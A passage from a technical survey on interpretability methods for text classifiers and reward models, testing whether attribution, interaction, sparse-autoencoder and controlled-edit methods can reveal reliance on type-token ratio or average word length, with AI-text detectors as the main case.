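Fein and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the models' internal numbers for wordy and concise answers, and removed that component from the numbers for every answer. DeBERTa's accuracy on wordy answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, close to its new accuracy of 45.8% on concise ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on wordy answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. The models had therefore been using a difference between wordy and concise answers, though the removed component may combine length with repetition and other differences.

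The bias also depends on the kind of answer. Skywork-Llama-8B gave longer answers somewhat higher rewards on a general benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27, but penalised wordiness in mathematics. Some of that correlation may be justified, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *BiasReducer* (2026) therefore collects pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other but people preferred the shorter one. Removing the effect of length entirely has a drawback. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods that weakened the link between length and reward more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

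Length is easier to explain with token scores than TTR because length is additive. The other quantities in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) are also additive, since they are counts of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

Researchers have computed token scores for reward models, mainly to improve training. A single reward for a whole answer gives a language model little indication of which parts were good. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, therefore divided it among the tokens according to their SHAP or LIME scores. If r is the reward and φᵢ the score of token i, the token receives

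rᵢ = r · exp(φᵢ) / Σ exp(φⱼ).

*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses the same kind of formula with gradient-based scores from a language model that acts as a judge.

If the reward were c times the number of tokens and the scores came from deleting tokens, this formula would correctly give every token exactly c. It gives wrong results when the reward is TTR. With the leave-one-out scores for "the cat sat on the mat", each "the" receives 0.121 and each other word 0.148. These shares add up to the TTR of 0.833, but both copies of "the" get a positive share even though the repetition lowered the TTR. When the reward is positive, the formula can produce only positive shares.

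Wrong shares do not necessarily spoil the training, because they still add up to the original reward. Koo and colleagues compared the trained models' answers with those from before this training, using a length-corrected win rate. Compared with a single reward, SHAP shares raised the win rate from 48.7% to 54.0% on one dataset but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.8% on another. A tuned combination of SHAP and LIME did better than the single reward on both, with 56.3% and 64.8%. These results show that token scores can be useful for training, but not that they reveal what a reward model prefers.

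Token scores can miss even a reward model's preference for length. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) replaces each token with a padding token and records the change in the reward. If the reward model counted padding like any other token, the replacement would leave the length unchanged, so the scores would not show a preference for length.

The effect of length on a reward model's score may not be additive either. If the reward stopped rising at 300 words, leave-one-out would give every word of a 400-word answer a score of zero, as it did for the TTR threshold.

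## Larger units, corpus averages and interaction scores

Researchers have tried to improve on single-token scores by scoring whole sentences, averaging token scores over many texts, or adding scores for groups of tokens. These methods still score parts of the input, and none of them returns a type-token ratio (TTR). Scores for groups come closest, because they can show that two copies of a word affect the output together.

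### Scores for sentences

Zafar and colleagues argue that a few highlighted sentences are easier to understand than many scattered words. They score sentences in two ways. The direct way runs SHAP by removing and restoring whole sentences. The indirect way adds up the token scores within each sentence, which also works for integrated gradients (IG). The direct way has far fewer combinations to sample, since 25 sentences have about 34 million subsets, while 500 words have about 10^150.

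They tested this on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They trained every network twice from different random starting weights and compared the top quarter of the units in the two explanations. Two networks that make the same predictions should have similar explanations. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical for 53% of the texts, while the top tokens never were. Sentences had a higher median overlap than tokens for all four networks on film reviews and medical abstracts, but for none of them on Wikipedia articles.

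A second test compared each trained network with a version that had random weights in its classification layers. Here, similar explanations would be a bad sign, and sentence-level explanations overlapped less than token-level ones in 10 of 12 cases. For BERT on film reviews, the two versions had no top sentences in common for 49% of the texts, compared with 8% for top tokens. Part of this difference is due to chance, because two random choices of three sentences out of 12 have nothing in common 38% of the time, while two random choices of 60 tokens out of 240 almost always share some. The 53% in the first test is better evidence, because two random choices of three sentences match exactly only once in 220 times.

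Direct sentence scores were also more stable than token scores. When Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text and network, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Indirect sentence scores were often less stable than token scores.

In a user study, paid online workers labelled texts that had either 10% of their content highlighted or no highlights. On film reviews, they were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words. On Wikipedia articles, they were right 62% of the time without highlights, 65% with highlighted sentences and 61% with highlighted words. The paper calls sentences significantly better than tokens, but the p-values for the differences in accuracy are 0.03 and 0.10, both above its corrected threshold of 0.017. The study also measured whether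 highlights help people find the true label, which is different from whether they help people learn what the classifier uses.

Scoring sentences instead of tokens does not solve the problem with TTR. The text "The cat sat. A dog ran. The bird flew." has nine words and eight types, so its TTR is 0.889, but each sentence by itself has a TTR of 1. Deleting the first or the third sentence raises the ratio to 1, so leave-one-out gives each of them −0.111. The middle sentence scores +0.056. If the first sentence has already been deleted, the third scores 0. "The" is repeated across the two sentences, not within either one, so a reader who examines only one of them will not find the repetition, however far apart they are.

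In a longer text, every sentence may get the same score. Suppose a text has 25 sentences of 20 words, and each of its 250 types occurs once in each of two sentences. Deleting any one sentence leaves 250 types in 480 words, which raises the type-token ratio from 0.500 to 0.521, so every sentence scores −0.021. Larger units would contain more of the repetition, but only the whole text is certain to contain all of it, and its score is just the classifier's output minus the value of the empty text.

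Average word length works better. If a sentence has n words with an average of s letters, in a text of N words with an average of m letters, its leave-one-out score is

n(s − m) / (N − n).

In a 500-word text averaging 4.5 letters per word, a 20-word sentence averaging 6 letters per word scores 0.063, about four times as much as a single twelve-letter word. A reader might notice that the high-scoring sentences have long words, but such sentences also tend to be formal or technical, so the reader could just as easily conclude that the classifier responds to formality.

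### Learned masks

The parts of a text that a classifier uses may not match sentence boundaries. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, train a second network to find these parts. It gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the token's embedding before the classifier processes it. Training favours masks that let the classifier find the correct label but leave it as unsure as possible when inverted. It also favours masks that cover a limited area and give neighbouring tokens similar values, which produces a few continuous stretches.

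Berman and colleagues tested the method on DNA sequences of 250 tokens and left text to future work. The classifier had to recognise which of four superkingdoms and which of 1,878 genera a sequence came from:

| Input | Accuracy, superkingdom | Accuracy, genus |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| With the mask | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| With the mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| With the inverted mask | 46.7% | 5.7% |

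The masks preserve most of what the classifier needs. The rounded masks are the easiest to interpret, showing about three separate stretches per sequence, but rounding loses much of the accuracy.

For TTR, the training goals conflict. If a text is equally repetitive throughout, a mask that keeps half of it removes a half that is just as repetitive, so the classifier cannot be confident about one and unsure about the other. A partly masked embedding is also not the embedding of any word, so the ratio is undefined for such a text, as it is along the path that IG uses. A mask could work better for average word length, since it could keep stretches with long words and remove those with short ones. The reader would still have to work out what the kept stretches have in common.

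### Averages over a corpus

Another approach combines the token scores of many texts to describe a whole class. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues applied it in *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022) to 38,760 web texts from eight registers (kinds of text such as news reports, how-to guides and song lyrics). They trained an XLM-R-based classifier 100 times on different random splits of the texts. In each run, they computed IG scores for the correctly classified texts, took the 20 highest-scored words in each text and averaged the scores by word and class. They kept only words that appeared in more than 70% of the runs.

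Without the filter, the top ten words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant" and "forebears", and none of the ten had appeared in more than three runs. To collect 100 stable words for a class, the researchers had to go down to rank 22,940 on average. The filtered list for informational descriptions starts with "abstract", and the one for how-to guides includes "how", "diy" and "recipe".

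The list for lyrics includes "lyrics", "poem", "yeah" and "tonight". Songs repeat their choruses, so a low TTR could be a useful cue for this class, but a list of words could not show that the classifiers used it. Rönnqvist and colleagues recommend the method for tasks "where keywords provide a suitable means of explanation".

The list also depends on how the scores are combined. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) uses the Anchors method to mark single occurrences of words that are enough to keep the classifier's decision. Some marks are noise. Suppose "the" occurs 50,000 times in a corpus and noise marks 1% of the occurrences, while "refund" occurs 200 times and Anchors marks 60% of them. Adding up the marks gives "the" 500 and "refund" 120, although "the" may have no effect on the classifier. Dividing by the number of occurrences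 corrects this but favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and is marked gets the highest possible score.

Mor and colleagues therefore compare a word's share of all anchors, A, with its share of all other occurrences, B:

score = A/α − (1/α − 1) · B,

where α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. A frequent word with only random marks has about the same share of both, so its score stays close to that share and does not benefit further from the noise. They also made the calculation up to 30 times faster, partly by skipping words that are unlikely to reach the top of the list. The speed matters because the original program took almost two days for 10,000 documents.

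Some researchers deliberately rank common words low when they combine attribution scores. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) combined LIME scores for a BERT model that assigns speeches in the Swedish parliament to one of two parties. The model was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% and 56% for two human annotators on a small sample. When the researchers divided each word's score by its number of occurrences, the list for the Moderates started with the Swedish words for "left-wing government" and "poverty alleviation" and ended with those for "as" and "one". They accept that a model can use small differences in the frequency of common words, but rank such words last because readers can learn little from them.

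Most of the effect of TTR would appear in these common words. If a model outputs the TTR, the leave-one-out scores averaged over a corpus of 500-word texts are about −0.001 for "the", which nearly always repeats, and about +0.001 for most rare words. The resulting list ranks words by how often they repeat within a text. A classifier that counts function words, which worked very well in Volansky's experiment, could produce a very similar list. So even an accurate, unfiltered list would not show whether a translation classifier had used TTR or function-word counts.

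If the model outputs average word length, the longest words come first in the attribution list. A reader might recognise this pattern if the noise is small enough, but neither this list nor the one for type-token ratio contains a ratio or an average.

### Scores for groups of tokens

Interaction scores can capture the repetition because a pair of tokens can have its own score. The scores come from the expansion that Bordt and von Luxburg use, in which the output v(S) for a set S of tokens is the sum of the terms m(T) for all groups T within S. If the TTR of the empty text is set to 0, the two copies of "a" in "a a b" have a joint term of −3/2, and each pair of an "a" and the "b" has a term of −1.

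The −1 for "a" and "b" is odd, since nothing repeats in "a b". It arises because the first word raises the ratio from 0 to 1 and the second cannot raise it further. If the empty text is given the value 1 instead, this term and the terms for single words become zero. The only remaining terms are for groups that contain both copies of "a": −1/2 for the pair and 1/6 for all three words. How clearly the scores show repetition therefore depends on the value chosen for the empty text, whose ratio is undefined.

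The terms also depend on which other words are present. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe m(T) as the joint effect of a group added to the empty text. If "b" is already present, the joint effect of the two copies of "a" is −1/3 instead of −3/2. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average over these contexts, and both give −11/12 here. In a text of 500 words in which each of 250 types occurs twice, the joint effect of two copies of the same word, with all the other words present, is only −0.002.

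Another option is the Fourier expansion,

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summed over all groups T,

which adds a group's term F(T) if an even number of its tokens are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. The terms for "a a b" in the two expansions, with the empty text at e, are:

| Group | m(T), e = 0 | m(T), e = 1 | F(T), e = 0 | F(T), e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "a" | 1 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
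| "b" | 1 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Both copies of "a" | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| One "a" and "b" | −1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| All three words | 1.17 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.02 |

All four columns describe the same model, and each reproduces its outputs exactly. The term for the pair of copies is negative in every column, but its size relative to the other terms varies widely.

### Interaction scores for long texts

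Calculating all the terms is possible only for short inputs. According to *TT-FSI* (2026), one exact method takes about 3^d operations for d inputs, or 3.5 billion for 20 words. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) handled about 1,000 inputs by assuming that the Fourier expansion is sparse, with only a few large terms.

SPEX replaces words with the "unknown" token and runs the classifier on many such masked copies. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to repair damaged digital messages. It then uses the outputs to compute three sets of 256 sums, each combining many terms. If one term dominates a sum, its pattern of sign changes across masks identifies its group of words. SPEX subtracts that term from the other sums and repeats the search.

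In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found the interaction between "never" and "fails", while single-word methods gave each of the two words a positive score. Kang and colleagues also measured how well the terms predict a DistilBERT classifier's outputs on film reviews with randomly masked words. The fit, R², is 1 for perfect predictions:

| Length of the review (words) | Terms found | R², SPEX | R², LIME |
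|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 256–511 | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

SPEX fits better at every length, although its advantage shrinks. It needs more than 35,000 classifier runs for a 300-word review.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs to about a tenth. They fit decision trees to the classifier's outputs on masked texts, calculate the trees' Fourier terms and keep the largest. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews. The method works best if interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a group has a large term, so do the smaller groups within it. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one token from a top group were also top groups. The trees did poorly on artificial functions without this structure. Thies and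 colleagues have since obtained lower errors than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets, using a faster way to calculate the trees' interactions and, for small inputs, a correction for the trees' own errors.

Other evidence points to sparse interactions in language models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a model's outputs on masked prompts. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) finds that most interactions are close to zero. These results concern models trained on ordinary language tasks, so they do not show that interactions would be sparse in a classifier that uses TTR.

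### Is type-token ratio sparse?

The answer can be calculated for a model that outputs exactly the TTR. In the earlier 500-word text, each of 250 types occurs twice. If the placeholder counts as a word but not as a type, the Fourier expansion has 750 terms besides the constant, one for each word and one for each pair of copies. These terms cover a tiny fraction of the 2^500 possible groups of words, and none involves more than two words. They are also perfectly hierarchical, since both words in every pair have their own terms.

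But all 750 terms have the same size, 0.0005, so no small subset dominates. The 200 terms that were enough for film reviews would give an R² of only 0.27 here. The best additive model, which uses the 500 single-word terms and ignores the pairs, would reach 0.67. SPEX would probably do poorly too, because with 750 equal terms spread over each set of 256 sums, few sums would have one dominant term. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail without sparsity. Using more sums would help but would require more runs of the classifier.

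Real texts also contain words that occur many times, such as "the". Every group of copies of such a word has a Fourier term, but these terms are all extremely small. Leaving them out hardly affects R², because a random half of the text almost always contains at least one "the". An explanation could therefore predict the outputs on masked texts very well while omitting the most repeated word in the text.

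Interaction scores add little for average word length, because the average is additive if each placeholder counts as a word of fixed length. The method then returns single-word scores that rank the words by length.

Even a complete set of terms may be hard to read. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are more difficult to interpret than single-token scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticizes SPEX's developers for comparing its groups with human annotations that were only flat lists, which could not show whether people understand the groups.

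For TTR, however, the complete list would contain 250 pairs, each made up of two copies of the same word, and all with the same score. A reader would probably guess from this that repetition matters, which no heat map for this text could suggest. The reader still could not tell that the model divides by the number of words. Masking keeps the text at 500 words, so a model that outputs V/500 for texts of any length would have the same interaction scores as one that outputs V/N.

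## Methods that test for a named property

A researcher who suspects that a classifier uses type-token ratio (TTR) or average word length can test for that property directly. The tests range from simple correlations to changes inside the network, and the simpler tests give much weaker evidence than the more demanding ones.

### Regression on features

The cheapest test computes the property for many texts and checks how well it predicts the classifier's output. Pylypenko and colleagues found almost no relationship with TTR in this way, but even a clear one would have meant little, because an accurate classifier's output is related to everything that differs between the classes. A better regression holds the true class and the text length fixed:

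s = a + b · TTR + c · log N + d · y,

where s is the classifier's score, N the number of words and y the true class (0 or 1). The coefficient b then measures whether texts with higher ratios get higher scores than other texts of the same class and length.

*Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (2024) provides this kind of within-class evidence. As average sentence length increased, one detector's accuracy fell to zero on human texts and became nearly perfect on machine texts, so it was labelling almost every text with long sentences as machine-written. But these texts may also share a genre or subject, and the detector could be responding to that instead.

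Correlated features make any regression hard to interpret. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) relates linguistic features to how well detectors perform under new conditions. For RoBERTa-based detectors and unseen language models, the correlation was 0.33 for the moving-average TTR and 0.29 for sentence length. With values this close, it is hard to tell which feature matters, or whether both are just correlated with a third that does.

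A regression also can't find a property that nobody listed. Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the COLING collection by hand. Human texts often had a space before a comma, probably from file processing, and almost every GPT-4o text had double line breaks. A detector could do well on COLING by using line breaks alone, and a regression on TTR and word length wouldn't reveal that.

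### Classifiers built on the features

Another approach is to train a new classifier on hand-crafted features and explain it with SHAP, which can score TTR directly if it is one of those features. Pudasaini and colleagues reduced their 38 features to 30, including TTR, and trained four standard classifiers. The table gives the range of the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine the share of AI texts that a classifier finds with the share of its "AI" labels that are right.

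| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | F1 if every text is labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF | 0.95–0.97 | 0.78 |
| PAN CLEF | COLING | 0.67–0.77 | 0.77 |
| COLING | COLING | 0.76–0.80 | 0.77 |
| COLING | PAN CLEF | 0.78–0.83 | 0.78 |

The last column was calculated for this report from the published counts. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may have helped the classifiers trained on it to generalise. However, only the score in the first row is far above what a classifier would get by labelling every text "AI". The best COLING classifier wrongly labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI.

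SHAP ranked the variety of parts of speech first in the PAN CLEF collection. In the COLING collection, it ranked the number of paragraphs first and the gzip ratio (a text's compressed size divided by its original size) second. TTR did not rank first in either, but its rank may understate the role of repetition because SHAP divides credit among overlapping features. The features also include the number of words and the number of distinct words, and repetition lowers the gzip ratio too.

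The classifiers' errors also depended on the generator. The best PAN CLEF classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and 0.4% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% and 18%, respectively. Averaging four classifiers greatly improved results on a third collection, Ghostbuster. For classifiers trained on PAN CLEF, it raised the F1 from 0.64 to 0.95, so the features carry information that transfers between collections.

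Short texts caused many of the errors. The AI texts that the COLING classifier missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught, although the medians were much closer, at 183 and 198. The missed texts also had a high average gzip ratio, 0.724. Length is a simpler explanation for this than the varied vocabulary or structure that Pudasaini and colleagues suggest, because gzip adds a fixed overhead to every file. A text of 14 words, the most common length among the missed ones, hardly compresses at all. The median ratio was only 0.557, which is consistent with a few very short texts raising the average.

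Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, rebuilt a detector from a 2023 competition and added 26 features, including TTR and average word length. The training texts were legal documents, tweets and Wikipedia articles, and the test texts were news and reviews. These F1 scores are averages over the human and AI classes, for English:

| Input to the classifier | Without the 26 features | With them |
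|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted features only | 0.409 | 0.427 |
| The same, plus a network's output based on word predictability | 0.875 | 0.877 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the hand-crafted features alone were no better than guessing on new kinds of text. The gains from the added features were smaller than the variation between training runs. Among the added groups, lexical diversity mattered most. Shuffling its values between texts lowered the final multilingual system's F1 by 0.035, compared with 0.299 for shuffling the predictability output. Lexical diversity and predictability may partly overlap, since a word that has already occurred is easier to predict.

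Other studies found a larger role for vocabulary. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, shuffling lexical diversity values among texts of similar length lowered accuracy by 22 to 45 percentage points. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, computed 284 features for texts from 30 language models. When they removed one group of features at a time, only removing lexical richness, a group of just three features, consistently hurt detection of unseen model families. On new kinds of text from new models, their linear classifier had an F1 of 0.81, against 0.70 for a neural detector.

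These results establish that vocabulary variety can separate human from AI text, so learning it could have helped a deep detector. But the SHAP values describe the new classifier, so they don't show whether any deep detector learned it. One could train the new classifier to imitate the deep detector's outputs instead of the true labels, but the explanation would then apply to the deep detector only as far as the imitation was accurate. Even if the two agreed on every test text, they could still rely on different cues, as with the classifier that only looks for two copies of "the".

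Feature names also need checking. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), on detecting machine-written Russian, reports that a value treated as the average similarity of neighbouring sentences was the standard deviation of that similarity, because the program had read the wrong column. A SHAP plot would have shown the correct number under the wrong feature name.

### Describing regions of a model's internal space

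Alshomary and colleagues explain an authorship model by describing regions of its embedding space, in which each text is a point. They averaged the embeddings of each author's texts, grouped similar authors into clusters and had a language model describe the style of every training text. This produced 1,470 style features, such as "passive voice". They then assigned each cluster the features that were unusually common in its texts. A new text is explained by the features of its nearest clusters.

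To test the clusters, they represented each text only by its similarity to the cluster centres and compared pairs of texts using those similarities. The results correlated with the original model's at 0.79. However, this calculation doesn't use the style descriptions, so shuffling them among the clusters would not change the correlation.

The evidence for the descriptions comes from two studies with human annotators. In the first, three annotators rated features from a text's nearest cluster at 2.41 out of 3 on average, against 2.10 for features from a distant cluster. In the second, four annotators tried to identify authors in 20 tasks with explanations and 20 without. The explanations raised their average accuracy from 57% to 77% when the model was right, but the annotators failed with or without explanations when it was wrong. An accurate description of how two texts resemble each other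 would help people in this way even if the model had used other features. Alshomary and colleagues say they did not test whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

The tool *IXAM* lets users choose the region. It draws a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and when a user zooms in on a group of authors, GPT-4o describes their shared style. A second program lists their most frequent grammatical features. Three graduate students used the tool to judge whether a model had picked the right author. Their average accuracy was 87%, the same as with fixed descriptions, but they were less confident when the model was wrong, with an average of 3.2 out of 5 against 4.3.

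The tool also highlights the passages that exhibit each feature, so users can check a claim about exclamation marks, for example. If the feature is a low type-token ratio, there is no passage to highlight. The developers warn that their explanations may not be faithful and suggest editing the texts to test them.

### Concept vectors

A concept vector represents a named property as a direction in the network's internal numbers. For TTR, one could collect texts of equal length with high and low ratios, record the internal numbers h for each, and subtract the averages:

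v = (average h for high TTR) − (average h for low TTR).

The slope of the class score s along v, ∇s(h) · v, then estimates how sensitive the classifier is to the property. Fein and colleagues removed a vector of this kind, the difference between wordy and concise answers, from reward models. Alshomary and colleagues cite earlier work that found vectors for the complexity and formality of words in pretrained language models.

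The method's weakness is that v contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts. If the texts with high ratios are literary and those with low ratios are technical, v is partly a direction for genre. Using two versions of the same text, one more repetitive than the other, removes most of this problem.

A property that researchers choose in advance may also be unimportant to the model. As a baseline for their clusters, Alshomary and colleagues averaged the embeddings of texts with known styles, such as those in a published set of 18. Comparisons based on these averages correlated with the original models' comparisons at only 0.23 to 0.56. For one of the two models, randomly chosen points did better, at 0.38.

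### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find directions without a list of properties. An autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses the internal numbers x at one token as a longer list of features f and then reconstructs x from them:

f = σ(W · x + b)

x̂ = W′ · f + b′

Here σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, so only a few features are active at any token. A language model then reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini's *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that uses such features to explore text classifiers. For a news classifier, the tool shows a feature for sports statistics beside the classifier's predictions and errors on the articles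 that activate that feature.

The most thorough application to machine-text detection comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the language model Gemma 2 as a detector and fitted autoencoders to its internal numbers at four layers. They kept only the features whose descriptions predicted well how active the feature would be in other texts. A simple linear classifier then made the decision from those features. F1 scores on COLING, in percent, were:

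| Classifier | Familiar kinds of text | New kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| The trained detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Features from the trained detector | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Features from Gemma before detector training | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| Counts of grammar and style features | 77.9 | 72.0 |

The classifier in the second row succeeded and failed on the same data as the detector, which suggests that the two use much of the same information. The detector in the third row works better on new kinds of text, but it explains a different model.

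Dugan and colleagues also tested the descriptions by giving each active feature's description to another language model and asking it to rewrite the text without that feature. They then compared the change in the classifier's score with the importance the method had assigned to the feature. The rank correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for COLING. The rewriting was not always precise. In one COLING experiment, the targeted feature changed by 0.25 and the others by 0.22, so much of the effect could have come from the others. When they kept only the well-described features, the rewriting was more precise, with changes of 0.63 in the targeted feature and 0.27 in the others.

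The most predictive features were narrow. One was active on the word "thorough", and another on a double colon after a bold heading, which occurred in 11 human reviews and over 54,000 by GPT-4o. The detector may really rely on narrow features, but the method would have had trouble finding TTR. The language model that writes the descriptions is given short snippets around the token where the feature is most active, and the TTR of a whole text can't be worked out from a snippet. TTR also doesn't fit the definition in *Position* (2025), which calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, because every text has a TTR and only the amount varies.

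Kuznetsov and colleagues did find a feature connected with repetition, number 8264 in layer 16 of Gemma 2. They interpreted it in two ways. In the first, called steering, they added the feature's direction d to the model's internal numbers while it was writing:

x′ = x + λ · A · d,

where A is the feature's highest observed value and λ sets the strength. The text became more repetitive in its ideas. In the second, they read the texts in which the feature was naturally most active, and there it responded to long common words typical of GPT's style. One reading suggests repetition and the other suggests word length. Repeating an idea in new words need not lower TTR anyway. Steering also reveals how a feature affects Gemma's writing, which need not match how a detector uses it.

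They also looked for features that respond to text length by comparing the longest tenth of human texts with the shortest tenth, and found two in this layer. But they had summed each feature over all the tokens of a text, so any feature that is active at a steady rate would appear to respond to length. Comparing each feature's average per token would have been a better test.

### Controlled edits

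Editing the text tests for a property without access to the network, but it is hard to change only one property. The 500-word text from earlier has 250 types, so replacing one copy of a repeated word with a synonym that appears nowhere else in the text raises its TTR from 0.500 to 0.502. The length stays at 500 words and the meaning hardly changes, but the synonym may be rarer or more formal than the original word, and the classifier might respond to that.

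The following design, an original suggestion, cancels most of these effects. Choose two places in a text where either "start" or "begin" would fit, with neither word occurring elsewhere, and make all four versions:

| First place | Second place | Types used |
|---|---|---|
| start | start | 1 |
| begin | begin | 1 |
| start | begin | 2 |
| begin | start | 2 |

The effect of variety is the average score of the last two versions minus the average score of the first two. Each word appears equally often in each position in both sets of versions, so the effect is exactly zero for any model that adds up one weight per word and position, whatever the words' frequency or formality. For a model that outputs TTR, the effect is 1/N. With 25 such word pairs in a 500-word text, the TTR changes by 0.05, which is more than the largest difference Pudasaini and colleagues found between the average human and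 AI texts.

A classifier that only checks whether "start" is present would also show an effect, because the word is in three of the four versions. Testing many unrelated pairs addresses this, because the sign of a word preference should vary from pair to pair, while the sign of the TTR effect should stay the same. Changing the distance between the two places tests whether the classifier responds only to nearby repetition. Using texts of different lengths helps to distinguish the effect of the ratio V/N from that of the type count V. If the classifier uses the ratio, one additional type should have twice as much effect in 250 words as in 500.

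To test for average word length, the editor replaces every occurrence of a word with a longer synonym, so that TTR stays the same. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" twenty times in a 500-word text raises the average by 0.2 letters. Longer synonyms also tend to be rarer and more formal, and the four-version design doesn't help with this. The editor needs pairs such as "thus" and "therefore", which differ by five letters but are both formal, and control pairs such as "about" and "circa", which differ in formality but not in length. A regression of the change in score on the changes in length, frequency and formality can separate the three effects.

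Published studies have changed several properties at once. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers of English with the versions that professional editors returned. In a sample, editing raised the average TTR from 0.407 to 0.412 and average word length from 5.20 to 5.25 letters. Among manuscripts written before ChatGPT, the share wrongly labelled as AI fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with the detector MAGE but rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with Fast-DetectGPT. The detectors therefore respond to style, in opposite directions. But the editors made a median of 196 changes per document, to grammar, word choice and sentence structure, so the small rise in TTR may not have contributed to either change in error rate.

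*Beyond Agreement* (2024) tests automated essay graders with edits that make the vocabulary more or less complex. A language model makes these edits, and more complex words are likely to be rarer and more formal as well as longer. The paper also tests reordering the sentences, which is a useful control. Reordering leaves TTR and average word length unchanged, so neither can explain a change in the output.

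*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* shows how easily the results of an edit can be misread. Shortening texts by 24% reversed 4 of 464 decisions, while lengthening them by 25% reversed 109. The researchers first concluded that the classifier was sensitive to length, then withdrew that conclusion because two changes of similar size had such unequal effects. But unequal effects don't rule out sensitivity to length, since a classifier that associates long texts with machines would reverse its decision on a human text only when the text got longer. Longer texts also have lower type-token ratios, so the experiment could not have separated length from repetition.

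### Changing the property inside the network

With access to the network, a researcher can alter its internal estimate of a property and leave the text alone. If u is a direction of length 1 that encodes the property, then

h′ = h − (h · u) u

removes it, and adding a multiple of u shifts it. Gurnee and colleagues showed in this way that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count. Dugan and colleagues set single features of their detectors to zero. Without the feature for "thorough", the score for "written by Llama" fell by 0.99 on average, measured in log odds.

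This kind of intervention is the best evidence that a network uses a direction, but it does not establish what the direction represents. The direction for TTR may also encode text length or topic. A researcher should therefore check that other properties remain readable after the direction is removed, and that removing a random direction has less effect. A negative result is also uncertain, because the network may hold a second estimate of TTR elsewhere.

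Combining the intervention with the synonym edits gives a stronger test. Suppose an edit that raises the TTR by 0.05 lowers the score for "translated" by 0.4. If the same edit has almost no effect once u is removed, the classifier's response to variety passed through u. The reverse test copies only the edited text's component along u into the network's activations for the original text, which should lower the score by about 0.4. None of the studies above included this experiment for TTR.

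### A procedure that combines the tests

*Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023) applied feature rankings, probes and contrasting examples to medieval Latin texts and found that each explained a different part of the model's behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses TTR or average word length could combine the methods as follows:

1. Measure both properties in the training texts and check whether they separate the classes among texts of similar length. Okulska, Stetsenko and colleagues (2023) offer an open-source program for this, *StyloMetrix*. Its Polish version computes TTR for word forms and for dictionary entries, and measures word length in syllables. If neither property separates the classes, the classifier had little reason to learn it by itself.
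2. Compute token scores for a few hundred texts and look for names, topic words and formatting marks. Mask these, retrain the classifier and see how much accuracy falls. A large fall means that ordinary word cues explain much of the performance.
3. Regress the classifier's scores on both properties, with the true class and text length held fixed. This step costs little and helps to decide which property to test first, but a weak result does not rule a property out.
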